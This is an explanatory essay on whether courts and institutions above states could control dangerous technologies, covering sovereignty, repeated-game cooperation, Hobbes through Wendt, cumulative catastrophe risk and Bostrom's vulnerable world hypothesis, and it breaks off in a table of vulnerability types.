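# Can international courts and institutions keep order over dangerous technologies without sovereign states?

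## What would it mean to have a global justice system without sovereign states?

A global justice system would be a body of law for the whole world, with courts to decide who has broken it. Parts of one already exist. Governments sign treaties, international judges hear disputes between states, and an international criminal court tries individuals for atrocities. But all of this depends on sovereign states, which write the treaties, pay the judges and employ nearly all the police and soldiers who could enforce the law.

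The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces proposals to put an authority above states, or in place of them, from ancient China, India and Greece through medieval Europe to the campaigns after the two world wars. The usual motive is fear of war, which grows as weapons become more destructive. Nuclear arms revived the idea in the 1940s. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI now give new reasons to ask whether separate states can control dangerous technology, and whether courts and other institutions could do so if states cannot.

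Everyday speech uses most of the relevant words loosely, starting with sovereignty.

### Sovereignty, force and anarchy

Sovereignty is supreme legal authority over a territory and its people, with no outside body entitled to overrule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* explains each part of this idea. Authority is a right to command, so an armed robber who can force a cashier to hand over money still lacks it. "Supreme" means that every other authority in the territory ranks lower, as the government of Pennsylvania ranks below the US constitution. Territory determines who must obey, so people fall under a state's law because of where they are, whatever their family, tribe or religion. Sovereignty also means that other states may not interfere in how a state governs itself.

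The state has a physical side as well as a legal one, and the German sociologist Max Weber described it in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He thought it hopeless to define the state by its goals, so he defined it by its special means, which is force. A state, for Weber, is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. Private people can still use force, but only as far as the state lets them. For example, a security guard may throw out a drunk because the law allows it.

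A state usually has both legal sovereignty and a monopoly of force, but it can have one without the other. A government may keep its flag, embassies and place in international bodies while militias run half the country. The state is still legally sovereign, but in the areas the militias run, it no longer has the monopoly of force by which Weber defined a state.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of an authority above states, as when many sovereign states exist together and none has a right to command another. *The assumption of anarchy in international relations theory* (2009) opens with a complaint from 1832 that "anarchy" is among the vaguest words in the language. Weber used the word differently, for a condition in which no social institution used violence at all, which does not describe the modern world.

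International anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, is compatible with a good deal of order. Chaos is disorder in which neither persons nor states can rely on protection from large-scale violence. Two neighbouring countries under anarchy can avoid chaos for generations, trading and settling their quarrels by negotiation. A civil war can bring chaos to a country that has a recognised sovereign. Showing that the world is anarchic therefore does not prove that it is chaotic, and ending anarchy would not automatically end chaos.

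Scholars have argued for decades over how much order anarchy allows. The "English school" of international relations, which includes Hedley Bull, holds that states form a kind of society with rules, even though no central power imposes them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that relations between states can resemble either Thomas Hobbes's lawless state of nature or John Locke's orderly civil society. If both are possible with no ruler over the states, the lack of a ruler cannot by itself explain why some states cooperate and others do not.

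### What could stand above states

Most international bodies are intergovernmental, meaning that they act by the consent of their members, and a state that dislikes a proposal can decline to take part. Human rights law began this way. In 1948 the great majority of states signed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not legally binding and had no enforcement provisions. Two covenants in the 1960s bound the states that joined them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the signatories would not let these commitments infringe their sovereignty.

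A supranational body can bind states by decisions they have not each approved. The European Union is the standard example. It grew out of a community that six states founded in the early 1950s to run their coal and steel industries jointly, and it now has a court and a directly elected parliament. Its members still govern their own defence, but they have less freedom over trade policy, and many have given up control of their currency. The encyclopedia describes this as pooling sovereignty, which fits because the members remain states, with their own police and armies. They can also leave and take back the powers they shared, as Britain did after its 2016 referendum.

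World government goes much further. It would be a single authority over all humanity that makes law, judges disputes and commands enough force to carry out its decisions. Some authors say "world state" for the same thing. The legal scholar Richard Falk listed the minimum such a government would need, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces his list:

- a third party settles every dispute peacefully, according to law, and nobody can opt out;
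- states and regional groupings disarm completely;
- a global body makes law and has the means of enforcing it;
- some form of central leadership exists.

Not everyone who writes about a world state accepts this demanding list. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist who thinks a world state is inevitable, says it would need only a binding procedure for decisions and a structure that can command a collective response to threats. It could leave national armies in place, and it would not need one leader with the final word. The philosopher Thomas Pogge wants to split ultimate authority, so that states keep it in some areas and a central body with coercive powers holds it in others.

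The main difference between these versions is disarmament. Under Falk's conditions, a state that loses a case has no weapons left to resist with, whereas under Wendt's it still has an army, and the world authority has to be confident that it can assemble a bigger one.

Falk did not want a world government. He thought humane governance was possible, and more likely, without one. The alternative is usually called global governance, which covers all the rules, bodies and networks people use to manage common problems across borders, with or without a world government. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, envisions regulators, judges and officials working directly with their counterparts abroad, "without coercion". Her critics see the lack of coercion as the weakness. Thomas Weiss, who studies international organisations, found the existing voluntary arrangements "so obviously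 inadequate" that he asked whether anything short of supranational institutions could be enough.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Nearly every proposal of this kind uses the word "court", and the word tends to cover more than a court can do. A legal order requires somebody to make the rules, somebody to judge who broke them, and somebody to enforce the judgment. Slaughter calls these jobs legislation, adjudication and implementation.

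Suppose a parliament has banned factories from pouring solvent into rivers, and one does it anyway. A judge hears the evidence, finds that the factory did it and orders the owner to pay. If the owner refuses, bailiffs seize the money, and if the owner bars the gate, police come with the bailiffs. Judges shape the law a little as they interpret it, but they work with rules made by others and rely on others to enforce their rulings.

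Without bailiffs and police to enforce it, the judge's order is a well-informed opinion about who is in the wrong. It can still be useful, because the owner may pay to protect their reputation, or customers may go elsewhere until the owner pays. But the outcome then depends on how much the owner cares about reputation and customers. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, is in roughly this position because it has no police force of its own.

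The same point applies on a larger scale. A world court with power over every dispute would meet only the first of Falk's four conditions. Anyone who wants a global justice system to take over from states therefore has to say who will write the law and who will carry out the sentences.

Older writers recognized the problem of enforcement. In the early fourteenth century, Dante wanted to solve it by making a universal emperor the supreme judge over all other rulers. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent congress to judge their quarrels. If a prince defied it, the other members would go to war against him together and share the cost. This plan settles who enforces the judgments, but it assumes that there are princes with armies.

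### Two readings of the question

"Without sovereign states" can mean two quite different things.

It can mean that states survive but are no longer sovereign in the matters a higher court covers. They still collect taxes and run police forces and prisons. But the court can rule against them, and it relies on them to carry out its rulings, which they do even when they lose.

It can also mean that states have dissolved, or that governments exist in name but have lost control of their territory. The court then has to keep order through whatever groups remain, such as local militias, companies and religious communities, or through a force it has managed to raise itself.

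Suppose a court orders a laboratory to stop work on a dangerous pathogen. In a world with states, the court sends its order to a government, whose police close the laboratory. Without states, the order would go directly to the laboratory, and it is not obvious who would enforce it, possibly against armed guards.

Evidence on whether a court can restrain existing states comes from how governments have responded to international judgments, how well they have kept treaties, and what happened when they agreed to limit their weapons. Evidence on whether a court can keep order after states have gone has to come instead from societies that had law but no state and from places where a state collapsed.

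Evidence about international courts and evidence about communities without police cannot replace each other. When a government pays compensation because international judges ordered it to, the money comes from a treasury that its own tax officials filled, under laws that its own courts enforce. We would learn very little about a world without treasuries from even a thousand such cases. Similarly, we may learn a lot about law among neighbours from a community that settles feuds without a police force, and still not know what to do about a government with nuclear missiles.

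### Cooperation with nobody in charge

Both readings face the same difficulty. People or states who would all gain from keeping an agreement may each gain more by breaking it. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tried out a game of this form on two colleagues in 1950.

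Now the players are two states, A and B, that have promised not to build a certain weapon. Cooperating means keeping the promise, and defecting means building the weapon in secret. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional names. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation, T = 5. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3, and if both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0.

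If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

A state that rules over both players can fix this by fining defectors. With a fine of 3 points, the 5 becomes 2 and the 1 becomes −2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Any reliable fine above 2 points would be enough. This arithmetic underlies the claim that order needs a sovereign, and the claim is hard to dispute for a game played only once.

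States, however, deal with each other repeatedly, which changes their incentives. Suppose each player follows a harsh rule called "grim trigger", cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever. Whether keeping the promise is worthwhile now depends on how much weight a player gives to later rounds. This weight is written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff in the round after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. The closer δ is to 1, the more the player values the future.

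A player who always cooperates receives R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now receives T once, and P in every round afterwards:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs in the table this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. Cheating gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.5, all the later rounds together (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on) count as much as today's, so the gain and loss cancel out. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses the same payoffs for two construction firms that bid against each other. When δ is 0.25, a firm that always defects against such an unforgiving rival averages 4 per round, more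 than the 3 it would get from cooperating, but when δ is 0.75 it averages only 2.

δ can also represent the probability that the players will meet again, and the mathematics is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people are supposedly more courteous in a village than in a big city because they expect to run into each other again.

So cooperation without a sovereign is possible, but this result has two limits. First, the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the temptation rises from 5 to 21 and nothing else changes, the players need a δ of at least 0.9. Second, the formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a single act of cheating can destroy the other side or put it permanently at the cheater's mercy, there are no later rounds in which to punish the cheater, so caring about the future doesn't protect either side.

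Temporary punishment also deters less than permanent punishment. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* work this out for a game in which cheating gains 1 point and each round of punishment takes 1 away. The ratio of gain to loss is the same as in the table above, so the same thresholds apply. δ has to be at least about 0.544 if the punishment lasts three rounds, and about 0.618 if it lasts only two. Deterrence is weaker still when the players know which round is last, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

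Even when δ is high enough, repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it or provide a way to reach it. Constant defection by both players is also stable, because neither can do better by changing course alone.

The grim rule also depends on information, because a player can only punish a defection that it knows about. The model assumes that everyone sees every move. Two governments that watch each other closely may come near to that, but a world of many small armed groups does not. Its δ would probably be lower as well, since some of those groups will not exist next year. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (2011) lists the number of players among the main influences on cooperation in world politics, along with shared interests and the "shadow of the future", which is another name for δ. It adds that the success of tit-for-tat depends partly on the institutions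 in which states negotiate.

A court that commands no force can still have a role. When one side accuses the other of cheating and the other denies it, a judge whom both trust can settle what happened. The wronged side can then retaliate without looking like the one who broke the deal. The players still have to carry out the retaliation themselves.

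## Why do some thinkers say a world of separate states cannot last?

Cooperation without a ruler works only if the side that gets cheated survives to retaliate. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people without a government could not count on surviving. Most later arguments for an authority above states borrow his reasoning, although Hobbes did not think states needed one.

### Hobbes and the exception he made for states

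In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes begins by claiming that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. So when two people want the same thing, each has some hope of getting it and some reason to fear the other. Someone who plants a good field has to expect others to join together and take it. Striking first is the sensible precaution, and since everyone can work this out, even people who would be content with what they have end up attacking. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust and glory.

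Thomas Hobbes called life without a common power a state of war, even when nobody was fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, and defined it as any period in which everybody knows that others are willing to fight. During such a period nobody builds, farms or sails abroad, because nobody can be sure of keeping the results. Hobbes thought people could escape only by setting up a common power that keeps them all in awe.

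Hobbes observed that kings have no common power above them. He compared them to gladiators, with weapons pointed at one another, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies in their neighbours' countries. But he did not conclude that they needed a ruler above them. He wrote that because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", their hostility does not lead to the misery of people without government, and their subjects go on planting and trading. Hobbes also approved of leagues between states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling "profitable for the time they last".

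This exception depends on how hard it was to destroy a state in the seventeenth century. A kingdom could keep its guns pointed at its neighbours and still protect its own people, because destroying it would take years of campaigning, whereas a person could be killed in a single night. If states ever became as easy to destroy as people are to kill, Hobbes's own reasoning would count against leaving them without a superior.

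### Saint-Pierre, Rousseau and Kant

The Abbé de Saint-Pierre wanted the princes of Europe to unite under a common power, as Hobbes's individuals had done. No member could leave his league, and the members would jointly wage war on any that defied it. He expected this to work because no ruler had more than a fraction of Europe's strength, so an aggressor would always face a stronger coalition. In return, the league would protect the princes' territory against invasion and their thrones against rebellion, and they could save more than half of their usual military spending.

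Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote a commentary on the plan in 1756, found it perfectly rational. He was more troubled than Hobbes by wars between states. He argued that by forming states, people had prevented private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". He thought that if the federation existed for a single day, it would last forever, because everyone would see how much they gained from it.

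Rousseau did not believe the princes would ever agree to give up their right to make war. He concluded that "No Federation could ever be established except by a revolution", and he suspected that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. His objection is to how the federation would have to be created, so someone can accept everything Saint-Pierre claimed about the finished federation and still think it wrong to try to build one.

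Saint-Pierre's plan is also weak because its members face a prisoner's dilemma. Every member loses money and soldiers in a joint war against a rebel, so each would rather the others did the fighting. A coalition strong enough to defeat the rebel may therefore never fight.

Immanuel Kant came closer than Rousseau to saying that states must submit to a common law, but then drew back. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that neighbours with no law over them wrong each other merely by living side by side, since neither gives the other any security. War cannot settle who is right, because it only shows who is stronger. A peace treaty ends one war but leaves each side free to find a pretext for another.

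Kant thought that individuals who live without a common government may force each other to accept one. He did not think that states may do the same, because each already has a lawful constitution inside its borders. He also saw a contradiction in the idea of a state made up of nations. Nations that obeyed one lawmaker would be a single nation, and he was writing about the rights of separate nations against each other.

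Yet a few pages later he wrote that the only reasonable way for states to leave their lawless condition is to give up their "savage (lawless) freedom" and form a state of nations that grows until it includes everyone. States do not want this, so they "reject in practice what is correct in theory". Kant therefore settled for what he called a negative surrogate, a league of free states that renounces war among its members and has no power to compel them. He hoped it would form around one powerful republic, because citizens who have to fight in a war and pay for it are slow to start one.

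Kant gives two kinds of reason for stopping at a league. One is that a state of nations is a contradiction, which would make the league the right final arrangement. The other is that states are unwilling to form a world republic, which would make the league only a stopgap, and a world republic would be worth considering again if they became willing. He also feared that a world monarchy would become a despotism. Even with a league, he wrote, there would be a constant danger of war breaking out again.

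None of these writers thought separate states were about to destroy each other permanently. Europe's wars were terrible, but it kept recovering from them.

### The atomic bomb and the end of Hobbes's exception

Albert Einstein had favoured a world government before 1945, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led him to campaign for one. "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable", he said that autumn in an Atlantic Monthly article. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reports that the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote it. Einstein thought the problem was older than the bomb, which had "merely made more urgent the necessity of solving an existing one", as Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* quotes him.

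He proposed a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. He wanted the United States to give this government the secret of the bomb, and not to share it with the Soviet Union or the United Nations in the meantime. He admitted that any government would be evil to some extent, but he feared another war more. In the text that a New Zealand newspaper printed in October 1945, now in the archive Papers Past, he warned that if nations did not create a world government by agreement, wars would go on until one power dominated the rest by force.

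In a second Atlantic article in 1947, excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein wrote that no member of a world government should be free to secede, and he accepted that this created a risk of civil war. He still thought a world government was certain to come, and that the open question was how much would be lost in establishing it.

Emery Reves, whose book *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) influenced the same campaign, blamed the nation-state itself. "The modern Bastille is the nation-state", he wrote, whether its jailers were conservative, liberal or socialist. He argued that states spend money on arms when people need it for other things, keep each other afraid, and build war machines that end up being used. If Reves was right, replacing bad governments with better ones would not help much, which challenges Kant's hope that a league of republics would keep the peace.

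The campaign faded after the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed and the Cold War set in, but its logic still appealed even to people who disliked the conclusion. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, American realists skeptical of utopias, decided around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. Bertrand Russell at one point proposed doing so by waging war on the Soviet Union, the kind of founding Rousseau had worried about.

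Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, later explained why nuclear weapons should matter so much to an argument from 1651. He argues that how large a state must be to protect its people depends on how destructive weapons are. Gunpowder and artillery made castles unsafe, which helped late medieval monarchs defeat feudal lords and replace their domains with larger territorial states. Missiles and nuclear weapons have now left territorial states unable to protect their people either. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) repeats Deudney's comparison of states to billiard balls, which stay whole when they collide, and his claim that nuclear weapons have turned them into eggs, which break.

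If Deudney is right, Hobbes's exception for states no longer holds, because a government that cannot stop incoming missiles can protect its subjects' industry only as long as its enemies allow it. Deudney claimed only that security now works better on a global scale and that integration has become more likely, not that states would merge. He has since argued for mutual restraint between states rather than a single hierarchy.

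The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that states differ from the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. A man who kills his neighbour in the night need not fear retaliation from him, but a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect it, because submarines and hidden missiles survive the first strike. Provided that their leaders are not suicidal, states can deter one another, and governments may sensibly prefer a tense stand-off to handing their weapons to a world state, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for four decades.

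The exposure Deudney describes and the deterrence Kavka describes are both real, but they concern different dangers. Deterrence helps prevent a deliberate attack by a government that wants to survive. It offers much less protection against a false alarm or an attacker nobody can identify.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Alexander Wendt agrees with Kavka that the danger of war cannot produce a world state by itself, and he adds a second obstacle. Hobbes gave people a reason to obey a state that already exists, but without one, the first person to lay down arms becomes a victim, so everyone waits. Nobody may therefore be willing to create a world state, even if fear explains why it would be useful once it existed.

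Wendt adds two mechanisms, the first of which concerns weapons. Deudney treats new technology as coming from outside politics, but Wendt argues that anarchy itself produces it. States cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they arm, and a state that finds a better weapon gains an advantage until the others copy it. Each round raises the minimum a state needs to be safe and makes war more destructive.

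The other mechanism is the struggle for recognition, an idea from the German philosopher Hegel. Besides physical safety, people want others to acknowledge them as independent persons with rights, and they sometimes die for it, as soldiers and revolutionaries do. A master can force a slave to acknowledge him, but Hegel thought this acknowledgement worthless because the master does not regard the slave as a person. The slave also resists when there is a chance. Relations in which only one side has full recognition are therefore hard to maintain, and Wendt expects them to break down eventually, even if that takes centuries.

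Wendt applies this to states as well as persons. A sovereign state keeps the right to decide that outsiders do not count and to kill them in war. As long as it does, people abroad have no secure recognition from it, and its own citizens have none from foreign governments, which keep the same right. He traces the consequences through five stages.

| Stage | What states grant each other | Why it does not last, according to Wendt |
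|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; each treats the others as enemies | The strong conquer the weak, or equals wear each other out and agree to mutual recognition |
| Society of states | Sovereignty, though limited wars continue | War grows more expensive, and people resist dying in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has promised to help the victim if a rogue state attacks |
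| Collective security | A promise that all will defend each | A member can still withdraw, rearm and attack |
| World state | Recognition that a common power enforces | It lasts |

Wendt allows for setbacks on the way to a world state. If Germany and its allies had won the Second World War, he argues, the peoples they conquered would either have revolted, restoring a world of separate states, or won recognition from their conquerors, producing a world state. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 years, but says his theory does not depend on the date.

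Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the hardest step, because states that already defend each other reliably have no obvious reason to want anything more. He answers that recognition which depends on somebody's goodwill is closer to charity than to a right. Weak states have little to lose by making recognition enforceable, but great powers have a lot to lose, and he expects them to give way only as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups that resent them. Writing in January 2003, he gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples.

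The opposite could easily happen. A great power that feels threatened by small, well-armed enemies can spend more on surveillance, defences and pre-emptive attacks, and it may become less willing to share command of its forces. Wendt says it seems clear which choice a rational great power should make. But his theory depends on people wanting recognition as much as safety, and great powers already have plenty of recognition.

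In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt had helped found constructivism, the school which holds that international politics depends on ideas and identities that people can change, and had coined its best-known slogan, "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon accused him of abandoning that insight. If people can change the structures they live in, a world state is possible, but history can also move away from it. Shannon added that Wendt relies on human choice to explain how the world moves through his stages, but neglects it when he predicts where they end.

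Wendt had tried to answer this objection in advance. He compared the process to a kitten growing into a cat. The kitten does not aim at the result, and the details vary, but it becomes a cat unless disease or death interrupts. In his view, people still choose how fast the world moves toward a single state and by which path. In his 2005 exchange with Shannon, Wendt replied that thinking about an end-state makes people aware of how their daily actions help or hinder it, gives them hope, and supports the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These benefits of believing in a world state are not evidence that one will come.

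The comparison with a kitten also raises a problem unrelated to free will, because a kitten can die before it grows up. In Wendt's theory, increasingly destructive wars push states towards union, but such a war could also kill most of the people who were supposed to unite. Deudney, who doubts that a world state is inevitable, takes seriously the possibility that states will go on tolerating anarchy until a nuclear war ends any progress towards one. Wendt also treats every setback as temporary and sets no deadline, so it is hard to think of anything that could happen by a given date and count against his theory.

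### The arithmetic of "sooner or later"

A more modest argument, which does not depend on inevitability, is that the present arrangement carries a risk every year and that this risk accumulates. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who complained that nuclear deterrence would have to last until "the death of the sun". The essay lists some of the ways deterrence could fail, such as a faulty warning system, a leader who panics or a third party that provokes an exchange. It adds that the superpowers came close to nuclear war in the Cuban crisis over an issue that did not affect the basic security of either.

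Suppose the risk of catastrophe is p each year and the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent every year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5 percent still leaves a risk of about 39 percent over the century. These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the yearly risk of a nuclear war, let alone of every catastrophe that separate states might cause.

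The formula's result depends mostly on the assumption that the risk never changes. Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every decade. The first ten years contribute a little under 10 percentage points, the next ten less than 5, and so on, so the total can never exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which is 20 percent. The total risk over all future time is about 18 percent, and more than half of it falls in the first decade.

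| Chance of at least one catastrophe within | Steady 1% a year | Steady 0.5% a year | 1% a year, halving every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 39.4% | 18.2% |
| 500 years | 99.3% | 91.8% | 18.2% |

A world of separate states can therefore be called "unsustainable" in an exact sense if its yearly risks of catastrophe, added up over the whole future, grow without limit. Catastrophe is then certain eventually. If the sum stays finite, and no single year is certain to bring disaster, there is a real chance of never having one.

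The fact that disaster is certain to come eventually can be surprisingly unimportant. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. The sum grows without limit, so disaster is bound to come, but the odds do not reach 50 percent for about 10³⁰ years. People should worry about how much risk falls in the next century or two.

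We can put Rousseau's worry about revolutions into the same terms. If founding a world government carried a one-off 30 percent chance of catastrophic war but removed the danger completely afterwards, it would be safer over a century than a steady risk of 1 percent or even 0.5 percent a year. It would be much more dangerous than a risk that halves every decade. A real world government would also have some yearly risk of its own, including the civil war that Einstein mentioned.

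So the case against separate states depends on whether they can keep reducing the risk without merging. They would have to do it through measures such as agreements, inspections and better warning systems, and a new weapon could undo their progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is concerned about this last possibility. He suggests that some future invention may devastate civilisation by default unless we change how we govern the world.

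### Waltz and Bull on order without a ruler

Kenneth Waltz and Hedley Bull both thought that separate states could keep a tolerable order, for different reasons.

Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the school called neorealism, agreed with Hobbes that states under anarchy must look after themselves. But he argued that when one state grows threatening, the others arm or form alliances against it. This balancing protects their independence, though nobody plans it. Waltz expected a world government to have its own interests, as national governments do, and to pursue them at its members' expense rather than act as a neutral judge. States would have strong reasons to fight to control it or escape it. He later argued that nuclear weapons make governments more cautious, because even a leader with poor judgement can see how destructive a nuclear war would be.

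Balancing against a rising power protects the survival of states more reliably than it protects peace, since one way to stop that power is to go to war with it. That was tolerable when great powers could fight and recover. To answer Deudney, Waltz would have to argue that fear of nuclear war will prevent every such war in future.

Bull relied less on fear and more on mutual benefit. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he described how states that recognise no superior still keep most of their treaties, respect each other's territory most of the time and protect ambassadors, because they all benefit from these rules. He also defended Hobbes's exception, arguing that anarchy is easier for states to bear than for individuals because states are stronger, much less equal to one another and do not need to sleep. Theorists in Bull's tradition regard a world government as unnecessary and possibly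 dangerous, because a powerful state could use the idea as a cover for empire.

Wendt also uses Bull's picture of the world, as the second of his five stages, but the two disagree about whether it can last. Wendt thinks limited war becomes intolerable and forces states to change. Andrew Hurrell, a later scholar of international society, gives Wendt some support without endorsing a world state. He argues that social, environmental and technological change has made a retreat to a simple society of independent states unworkable.

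### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the record of wars shows separate states gradually learning to live together. He measured deaths as a share of population because he thought the important measure was a person's chance of dying violently. By his figures, battle deaths fell from about 300 per 100,000 people a year at the height of the Second World War to under 1 in the early twenty-first century. He also pointed out that no two great powers had fought each other since the Korean War. His figures stop before the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine, which pushed battle deaths up again.

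The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, disputed whether such data can show a trend. The sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that most wars are small and a very few kill more people than all the others combined. An average over a period with no giant war will therefore be much too low, just as a decade without a major earthquake is little evidence of how dangerous a fault is. Cirillo and Taleb collected more than 500 conflicts from the past two thousand years, adjusted the deaths for population, and fitted the largest with methods designed for extreme events. They found that the true average is well above the one a simple calculation gives. They also tested the gaps between the largest wars and found no trend. Wars that kill ten million people come more than a century apart on average, so several decades without one are not unusual.

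The political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied a shorter period with better records. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he used data on conflicts between states since 1815 to examine separately how often states start them and how deadly they become. He measured frequency by dividing the number of uses of force by the number of pairs of countries that could plausibly fight each other, since more states create more opportunities for war. The rate rose through most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and dropped only after the Cold War. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones.

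Pinker has answered that he was describing a decline that had already happened, and that he never claimed a giant war was impossible. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open the possibility that matters most here, since Saint-Pierre and Einstein were trying to prevent the rare, enormous war. We can learn little about such a war from a fall in deaths in ordinary ones.

The absence of a third world war since 1945 is only weak evidence about the yearly risk of one. By the yearly-risk formula, if the risk had been 1 percent in each of the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the chance of avoiding such a war throughout would have been about 44 percent. At 0.5 percent a year, it would have been about 67 percent. Neither chance is low enough to make the outcome surprising, so we cannot tell from the record which rate is closer to the truth. The record does count against much higher rates, because at 3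 percent a year the chance would have been only about 8 percent.

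## How could new technology make the present order fail?

Since 1945, separate states have lived with one technology that could destroy them all, and only governments have been able to build it. A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are expensive and difficult to make. This is an accident of physics. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

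"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a scenario in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government that believes him can close the physics departments, but the expelled students will guess at the reason, and physicists abroad will make the discovery anyway. In the optimistic version, a few cities are destroyed before the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them. In the pessimistic version, government breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build one.

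### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck rather than wise policy. If someone did, people could not un-invent it.

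The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

- states cannot watch and intercept people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose;
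- there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake;
- people and states have the usual wide range of human motives, so many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". The condition he describes is broader than anarchy as international relations scholars use the term, because it includes a lack of control inside states as well as above them. A monopoly of legitimate force, in Weber's terms, does not eliminate illegitimate force, and even a well-run country has some murders. Countries have survived this because a murderer can usually kill only a few people.

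He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people (1.2 billion today), or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. That death toll is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by 15 percent or less, and most of the loss was made up within a few years. He set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in government. People who distrust surveillance might still accept it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

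Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, it makes the case against separate states more urgent than a small yearly risk that accumulates would, because a single discovery could raise the risk from low to overwhelming within months.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why |
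|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Any of a great many individuals or small groups | A few of them want destruction |
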